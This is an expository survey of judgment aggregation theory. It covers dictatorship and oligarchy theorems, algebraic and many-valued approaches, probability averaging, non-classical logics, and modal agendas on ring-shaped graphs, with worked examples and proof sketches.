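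Under the first three conditions, Dietrich proves a dictatorship theorem for systematic rules that always produce complete and consistent judgments. It covers any non-affine agenda that contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions and a consistent set that becomes inconsistent when all its members are negated. The last requirement rules out inverse dictatorships, so the theorem need not assume unanimity.

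The framework also allows people to vote on the standards of rationality. Suppose three people judge whether x is at least as good as y, whether y is at least as good as x, and whether preferences must be complete, meaning that any two options must be ranked in at least one direction. Their ballots are 000, 011 and 101. The majority outcome, 001, requires completeness but leaves x and y unranked. This inconsistency cannot arise with two options when completeness is fixed in advance. Dietrich shows that once people vote on the standards, every systematic rule for two options is a dictatorship.

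Some modal operators weaken the connections between questions. Two propositions can each be probable without their conjunction being probable. So if the judges in the contract case vote on whether there was probably a contract, probably a breach, and probably both, the outcome 110 is consistent. The only remaining constraints are that "probably both" entails "probably a contract" and "probably a breach", and majority voting preserves these. However, the judges have then voted only on whether something is probable, and they may want to say how probable it is.

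### Degrees of truth and structure-preserving maps

Pauly and van Hees let people accept propositions to more than two degrees. Their theorem extends List and Pettit's result to any finite number of degrees, and again only dictatorships satisfy the conditions. Dietrich observes that they generalised people's attitudes to propositions, while his own work broadened what propositions can express.

An algebraic argument shows why extra degrees may not help. Herzberg (2015), in *Universal algebra for general aggregation theory*, represents a systematic rule as a function f that turns each issue's column of answers into the group's answer. In the contract case, the columns are 101 for p, 110 for q and 100 for p∧q, which combines the first two digit by digit with "and". A consistent group must combine its answers in the same way, so f(100) must equal f(101)∧f(110). Majority voting violates this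 because it gives f(101) = f(110) = 1 and f(100) = 0.

A function that respects "and", "or" and "not" in this way is a *homomorphism*, a map that preserves algebraic structure. For three voters, the columns 100, 010 and 001 combine under "or" to give 111, and f(111) is 1 by unanimity, so f must give 1 for at least one of the three. Any two of them combine under "and" to give 000, and f(000) is 0, so f cannot give 1 for both. There is therefore exactly one voter whose acceptance is enough for the group to accept when the other two reject. Whenever this voter accepts an issue, so does the group, because the issue's column is an "or" that includes the voter's own column. If the voter rejects the issue, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the group rejects it too, so the voter is a dictator.

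Herzberg represents degrees using the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, in which truth values lie between 0 and 1. If p has degree x and q has degree y, then ¬p has degree 1−x and the "strong disjunction" p⊕q has degree x+y, capped at 1. Herzberg proves that on sufficiently rich agendas, systematic rules that always give coherent degrees and respect unanimous rejection correspond to homomorphisms, maps that preserve these operations.

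He then mistakenly claims that weighted averages are homomorphisms when every real number between 0 and 1 is a possible degree, which would allow many rules without a dictator. Suppose two people give p the degrees 1 and 0, and the group takes the average, 1/2. They also give p⊕p the degrees 1 and 0, so the average is again 1/2. But if the group gives p the degree 1/2, it must give p⊕p the degree 1.

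The same test shows that only dictatorships remain. Adding a column of 0s and 1s to itself with ⊕ leaves it unchanged, so the group's value v for that column must satisfy v⊕v = v, which means v is 0 or 1. On such columns, f therefore behaves as in the yes/no case, and some voter d is decisive. Taking the minimum of any column and the column in which only d has a 1 sets everyone else's degrees to 0. This does not change the group's value, because a homomorphism preserves minimums and the group's value for d's column is 1. The group's value therefore depends only on d's degree.

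The last step is to show that the group's degree for p equals d's. If d gives p degree 1/2, d gives ¬p the same degree, so the group must also give p and ¬p equal degrees, which is possible only at 1/2. If d gives p degree 1/3, p⊕p and ¬p have equal degrees, which fixes the group's degree for p at 1/3. Similar equations fix every other fraction, and the remaining numbers follow because f preserves order. Herzberg left open whether rules without a dictator exist if degrees must be fractions, and this argument shows that they do not.

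The algebraic approach also applies to logics other than Łukasiewicz's. Intuitionistic, modal and relevance logics each have their own class of algebras. A similar correspondence between rules and homomorphisms holds for any logic in which equivalent formulas can replace each other inside larger ones, as long as combining several copies of an algebra in the logic's class gives another algebra in that class.

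### Probabilities and weighted averages

In Łukasiewicz's logic, the degrees of truth of p and q determine the degree of every compound of them, whereas the probabilities of p and q need not determine the probability of a compound. If p and q each have probability 1/2, "p or q" may have any probability from 1/2 to 1. Its probability must be the sum of theirs only when p and q exclude each other, and averaging several people's probabilities preserves that equality.

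Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, adapt a theorem by Dietrich and List to show that, on most agendas, a rule satisfying independence and *consensus compatibility* must be a weighted average. The group's probability for every proposition is then an average of the individual ones, with fixed weights that add up to 1. Consensus compatibility means that if everyone's probabilities are consistent with some proposition being certain, the group's probabilities must be too, even if the proposition is not on the agenda. A dictator has weight 1, but any other weights are also possible.

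Herzberg retells the central step from a 1981 proof by McConway. Suppose one function S turns individual probabilities into the group's for every proposition. For exclusive propositions, the group's probabilities must add up, so with two people

S(0.2, 0.5) = S(0.2, 0) + S(0, 0.5).

Each person thus makes a separate contribution. Because this contribution is additive and never negative, it must be proportional to that person's probability, and the constants of proportionality are the weights.

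The theorem requires more than four propositions, counting negations, that are neither certainly true nor certainly false. It also excludes *nested* agendas, whose propositions form a chain of implications. Suppose experts estimate the probabilities that the sea will rise by at least one, two and three metres. The only constraint is that the probabilities must not increase along this list. An odd number of experts can take the median estimate for each proposition. These medians always satisfy the constraint, although the median is not a weighted average.

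In the contract case, each judge is certain of every answer. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives p and q a probability of 2/3 each and p∧q a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are coherent, because if each condition fails with probability 1/3, both hold with probability at least 1/3. But a court has to reach a verdict. If it accepts only the propositions with a probability above 1/2, it returns to the inconsistent judgment 110, accepting p and q but rejecting p∧q. Dietrich and List (2014), in *From Degrees of Belief to Beliefs*, prove a similar impossibility theorem for turning degrees of belief into yes/no beliefs, except in simple cases. Averaging therefore helps a group that can act on probabilities, such as a panel of forecasters, more than it helps a court.

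Averages can also conflict with learning. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, a is "population ageing strains the healthcare and pension systems" and b is "the country needs new immigration policies". The last two columns show what happens when people learn that one of these is true and update by the standard rule, dividing the probability of a∧b by that of the proposition they have learned:

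| | a | b | a∧b | b after learning a | a after learning b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.75 |
| Person 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| Update first, then average | – | – | – | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Average first, then update | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.824 |

All three members give a the probability 0.7, but they disagree about b. The order of averaging and updating makes no difference when they learn a, but it does when they learn b. Gordienko and colleagues prove that the two orders agree whenever the members start with the same probability for what they learn. This condition is a strong restriction, because groups often look for evidence on the points that divide them.

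### The boundary for degrees

Probabilities and Łukasiewicz degrees differ in how tightly the degrees of the premises constrain the degree of the conclusion. Duddy and Piggins (2013), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, vary this constraint directly. In their model, when premises entail a conclusion, they set only a lower bound on its degree, which a *triangular norm* calculates from the premises' degrees. For two premises with degrees x and y, three common norms give min(x, y), xy and max(0, x+y−1).

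Under standard assumptions, the group's degrees can be deductively closed without giving anyone a veto exactly when the norm has a *zero divisor*, meaning that two degrees above 0 can combine to give 0. Suppose one judge gives p, q and p∧q the degrees 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. The averages are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Under the three norms, the group must give p∧q at least 1/2, 1/4 and 0 respectively, so the averages are deductively closed only under the third. That norm has a zero divisor, since 1/2 and 1/2 combine to give 0, while the other two norms have none.

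Without zero divisors, vetoes arise in much the same way as oligarchies. Suppose the group gives p a positive degree when only the members of a coalition C accept it, and gives q a positive degree when only the members of D do. The group must then give p∧q a positive degree, although only those who belong to both C and D accept it. If the same coalitions are effective for every proposition, the overlap of any two effective coalitions is therefore also effective. Some person then belongs to all of them and can keep the group's degree for any proposition at 0.

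### Variables with many possible values

Many questions are about a quantity, such as a country's output. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts estimate output per worker, employment and GDP, and the medians of their estimates are inconsistent. The averages are also inconsistent, since 103,000 euros per worker times 30 million workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. Averaging keeps probabilities consistent because the constraints on them involve only sums, but GDP is the product of output per worker and employment.

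In the same paper, Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for issues with any number of possible values. It applies whenever there is an inconsistent set of answers to at least three issues that becomes consistent when one removes any answer. No rule then meets all of the following requirements:

- It accepts every profile of consistent evaluations.
- Its outcome is always consistent.
- It is anonymous.
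- It is *pairwise neutral*. If a group splits into two camps, each with its own set of answers, and one camp prevails, then it would also prevail if the camps exchanged answers.
- It is independent.
- It satisfies *reinforcement monotonicity*. If one more person adopts the group's answers as their own, the group's answers stay the same.

Earlier theorems for issues with more than two values applied only when the issues were connected in much more specific ways. This theorem covers any case in which one variable is a function of two or more others that can vary freely.

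The theorem also covers probabilities, so averaging must violate one of its requirements. With equal weights, it violates only reinforcement monotonicity. If half of a group estimates 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15. When someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises instead of staying at 15. Dietrich and List show that a rule accepting all consistent profiles can be safe from manipulation only if it is independent and satisfies reinforcement monotonicity. Under averaging, an expert who thinks the group's figure is too low can raise it by exaggerating. A median resists this because someone already above it cannot move it by going higher.

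Dietrich and List consider two ways to keep the median. The experts can take the medians for output per worker and employment and multiply them, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. This is premise-based voting applied to numbers, and it requires an agreed list of premises, which may not exist for a system as interconnected as the climate. The median also works on every variable if the experts' estimates happen to be *comonotonic*, meaning that of any two experts, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The same expert then has the median estimate on every variable, so the outcome is consistent. The three experts' estimates are not comonotonic, because the expert with the highest estimate of output per worker has the lowest estimate of employment.

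Inconsistency may also become less likely in large groups. Suppose the experts err independently, and each has a better than even chance of not overestimating a variable and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. As the group grows, the probability that every median equals the true value approaches 1, and the medians are then consistent because the true values are. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic, since experts share evidence that can mislead them all.

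### Logics in which majorities never contradict themselves

Dietrich's general logics are all monotonic. Porello's *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics* examines several logics weaker than classical logic, including some that are not monotonic. Weakening the logic often changes little. In intuitionistic logic, which rejects the principle that every proposition is either true or false, p, q and ¬(p∧q) are still jointly inconsistent. Majority voting is safe on an agenda exactly when each minimally inconsistent set has at most two members, as in classical logic. The same holds for the Lambek calculus, in which the order of the premises matters.

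*Linear logic* treats premises as resources, and a proof must use each one exactly once. Suppose a euro buys a coffee. If I have a euro, classical logic lets me conclude that I have the coffee and still have the euro. In linear logic, buying the coffee uses up the euro.

This separates two meanings of "and" that coincide in classical logic. One proves the *multiplicative* conjunction p⊗q by proving p from some of the premises and q from the others. One proves the *additive* conjunction p&q by proving each of p and q from all the premises. Together, the premises p and q prove p⊗q but not p&q, because the proof of p would leave the premise q unused.

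With the multiplicative "and", the contract case is still contradictory. But in the part of linear logic that has only additive connectives, every contradiction involves exactly two propositions. Any two majorities share a member, so majorities can accept both propositions only if that member's own judgments are contradictory. Majority voting on consistent judgments is therefore consistent on every agenda. Accepting p and q but rejecting p&q is no longer a contradiction. If proofs may leave premises unused, the paradox returns.

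In linear logic, a proof of a contradiction must use every premise, so {p, ¬p, q} counts as consistent. Porello therefore requires individuals' judgment sets to be *robustly* consistent, meaning that every subset must also be consistent.

He suggests that individuals could reason classically while the group reasons in the additive logic. This has some appeal in the contract case, where one majority finds a contract, another finds a breach, and no majority finds both. Under the additive logic, the court cannot combine findings that rest on different majorities. But a defendant or a higher court will probably read the judgment classically and still see a court that affirms both conditions for liability yet denies it.

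### Voting on what is necessary

Modal logic includes ordinary propositional logic, so the earlier impossibility theorems apply to it whenever people vote on p, q and p∧q. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) asked whether the impossibility still holds if every proposition must contain a modal operator. Their agenda consisted of □p, □□p, □□□p and so on, together with the negations. In earlier work on graph aggregation, modal formulas constrained the graphs that people submitted, whereas here everyone knows the graph and votes on the formulas.

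Suppose four worlds, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring. Each has exactly one arrow, which leads to the next world, and the arrow from world 3 leads back to world 0. A separate starting world, at which people judge each formula, has arrows to worlds 0 and 1. There, □p is true if p holds at worlds 0 and 1, and □□p is true if □p holds at both, which means that p holds at worlds 1 and 2. Each further □ moves the pair one step around the ring.

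Let P_w be the proposition that p holds at world w and at the world after it. The first four formulas on the agenda express P₀, P₁, P₂ and P₃, and the fifth expresses P₀ again. The infinite agenda therefore contains only four different questions. For example, the worlds could be the seasons, starting with spring, and p could mean that a mountain road is open. P₀ then means that the road is open in spring and summer, P₁ in summer and autumn, P₂ in autumn and winter, and P₃ in winter and spring.

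There are sixteen ways to choose the seasons in which the road is open, but they produce only ten ballots:

| Seasons in which the road is open | Ballots (P₀P₁P₂P₃) |
|---|---|
| No two in a row | 0000 |
| Exactly two, in a row | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| Exactly three | 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001 |
| All four | 1111 |

If the road is open in spring and summer (P₀) and in autumn and winter (P₂), it is open all year, so P₁ must also be true. The set {P₀, P₂, ¬P₁} is therefore inconsistent, and minimally so, because any two of its members can be true together. Three people who submit 1111, 1000 and 0010 each hold consistent views, but the majority outcome, 1010, is inconsistent because it accepts P₀ and P₂ and rejects P₁.

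Nagai and Ono require unanimity and *positive-negative neutrality*. The second axiom applies when the people who accept a proposition in one profile are exactly those who reject it in another. The group's judgments on that proposition in the two profiles must then be opposite. This axiom implies independence. Suppose the same people accept P₀ in two profiles, and take a third profile in which exactly those people reject P₀. The group's judgment on P₀ in the third profile must be the opposite of its judgment in each of the first two, so those two judgments are the same.

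Their theorem covers rings of r worlds in which each arrow leads k places ahead. The numbers r and k must have no common factor, so that repeated steps of k reach every world, and k must be smaller than r/3. The starting world must have arrows to worlds 0 and k, and any other arrows from it must lead to worlds between those two. On every such graph, only dictatorships satisfy the two axioms. The example has r = 4 and k = 1, the smallest ring that meets these conditions.

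### Why the ring leads to a dictator

The proof for the ring of four again follows winning coalitions. Suppose C wins on P₁, and let D be any group of other people:

| | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Members of D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group | must be 1 | 1 | must be 1 | 1 |

The group accepts P₁ because C wins on it, and accepts P₃ because everyone does. P₁ and P₃ together imply that the road is open all year, so the group must also accept P₀. Exactly the members of C and D accept P₀, so C and D together win on it. Since the ring looks the same from every world, the same step leads from P₀ to P₃, from P₃ to P₂, and from P₂ back to P₁. The same coalitions therefore win on all four propositions, and they still win when they gain members.

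Let C and D be any two winning coalitions. Let the people in both submit 1111, those only in C 1000, those only in D 0010, and everyone else 0000. The group accepts P₀ because of C and P₂ because of D, so it must accept P₁. Only the people in both coalitions accept P₁, so the overlap of C and D is also a winning coalition.

It follows that there is a smallest winning coalition, M, and that the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of M does. The rule is therefore an oligarchy, and the argument so far has used only unanimity and independence. Suppose M has at least two members. If one of them is the only person to reject P₀, the group rejects it. By positive-negative neutrality, the group must then accept P₀ when that member is the only person to accept it. But the group accepts P₀ only if the other members of M do too. So M has a single member, who is a dictator.

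In this setting, the rule of accepting only what everyone accepts satisfies independence and unanimity and never produces a contradiction. On the ballots 1111, 1000 and 0010, for example, its outcome is 0000. Only the requirement to treat yes and no equally excludes this rule, just as systematicity excludes it on the contract agenda. Nagai and Ono's claim that their results show the failure of independent aggregation is therefore too strong.

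### How much depends on the graph

The connections between the formulas come entirely from the ring. If every graph were possible, people could combine their answers to □p, □□p and the rest in any way, and majority voting would always give a consistent result. If the only restriction were that every world has an arrow to itself, □□p would entail □p, □□□p would entail □□p, and so on, and majority voting preserves such implications. On the ring, each modal judgment is a statement about two ordinary facts, so a committee that votes on whether the road is open in each pair of neighbouring seasons has the same problem without any modal logic. The theorem shows that an impossibility can arise with very little vocabulary, but it gives no reason to expect one for every kind of judgment about necessity.

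A variant of the theorem needs no starting world. Let each world on the ring of four have arrows to itself and to the next world, and let the agenda be □p, □◇□p, □◇□◇□p and so on, judged from world 0. For □◇□p to be true there, ◇□p must hold at worlds 0 and 1, so □p must hold at world 0 or 1, and also at world 1 or 2. □p at world 1 satisfies both conditions. If □p holds at worlds 0 and 2 instead, p is true everywhere, so □p holds at world 1 too. □◇□p is therefore true at world 0 exactly when p holds at worlds 1 and 2, which is P₁. Each further □◇ moves the pair one more step, and the same ten ballots result. In general, this works if the set of step lengths is symmetric, meaning that, for some fixed k, it contains k−a whenever it contains a.

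To avoid a dictator without requiring everyone's agreement, a group can give up independence. It can take a majority vote on each proposition and then add whatever follows from the accepted ones. On the ballots 1111, 1000 and 0010, the majority vote gives 1010 and adding the consequences gives 1111, so the group declares the road open all year although only one member believes it. The group can also use a sequential rule, although the outcome again depends on the order. If it decides P₀ and then P₁, it must reject P₂ and ends with 1000. If it starts with P₂ and then P₁, it ends with 0010, and if it decides P₀ and P₂ first, it ends with 1111.

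Checking consistency at every step of such a procedure can be slow in general, but on these rings it only requires checking whether the pairs or longer stretches of worlds that the group has accepted cover another one. When the starting world has arrows to all the worlds from 0 to k, Nagai and Ono's algorithm completes the procedure in time proportional to r times k.
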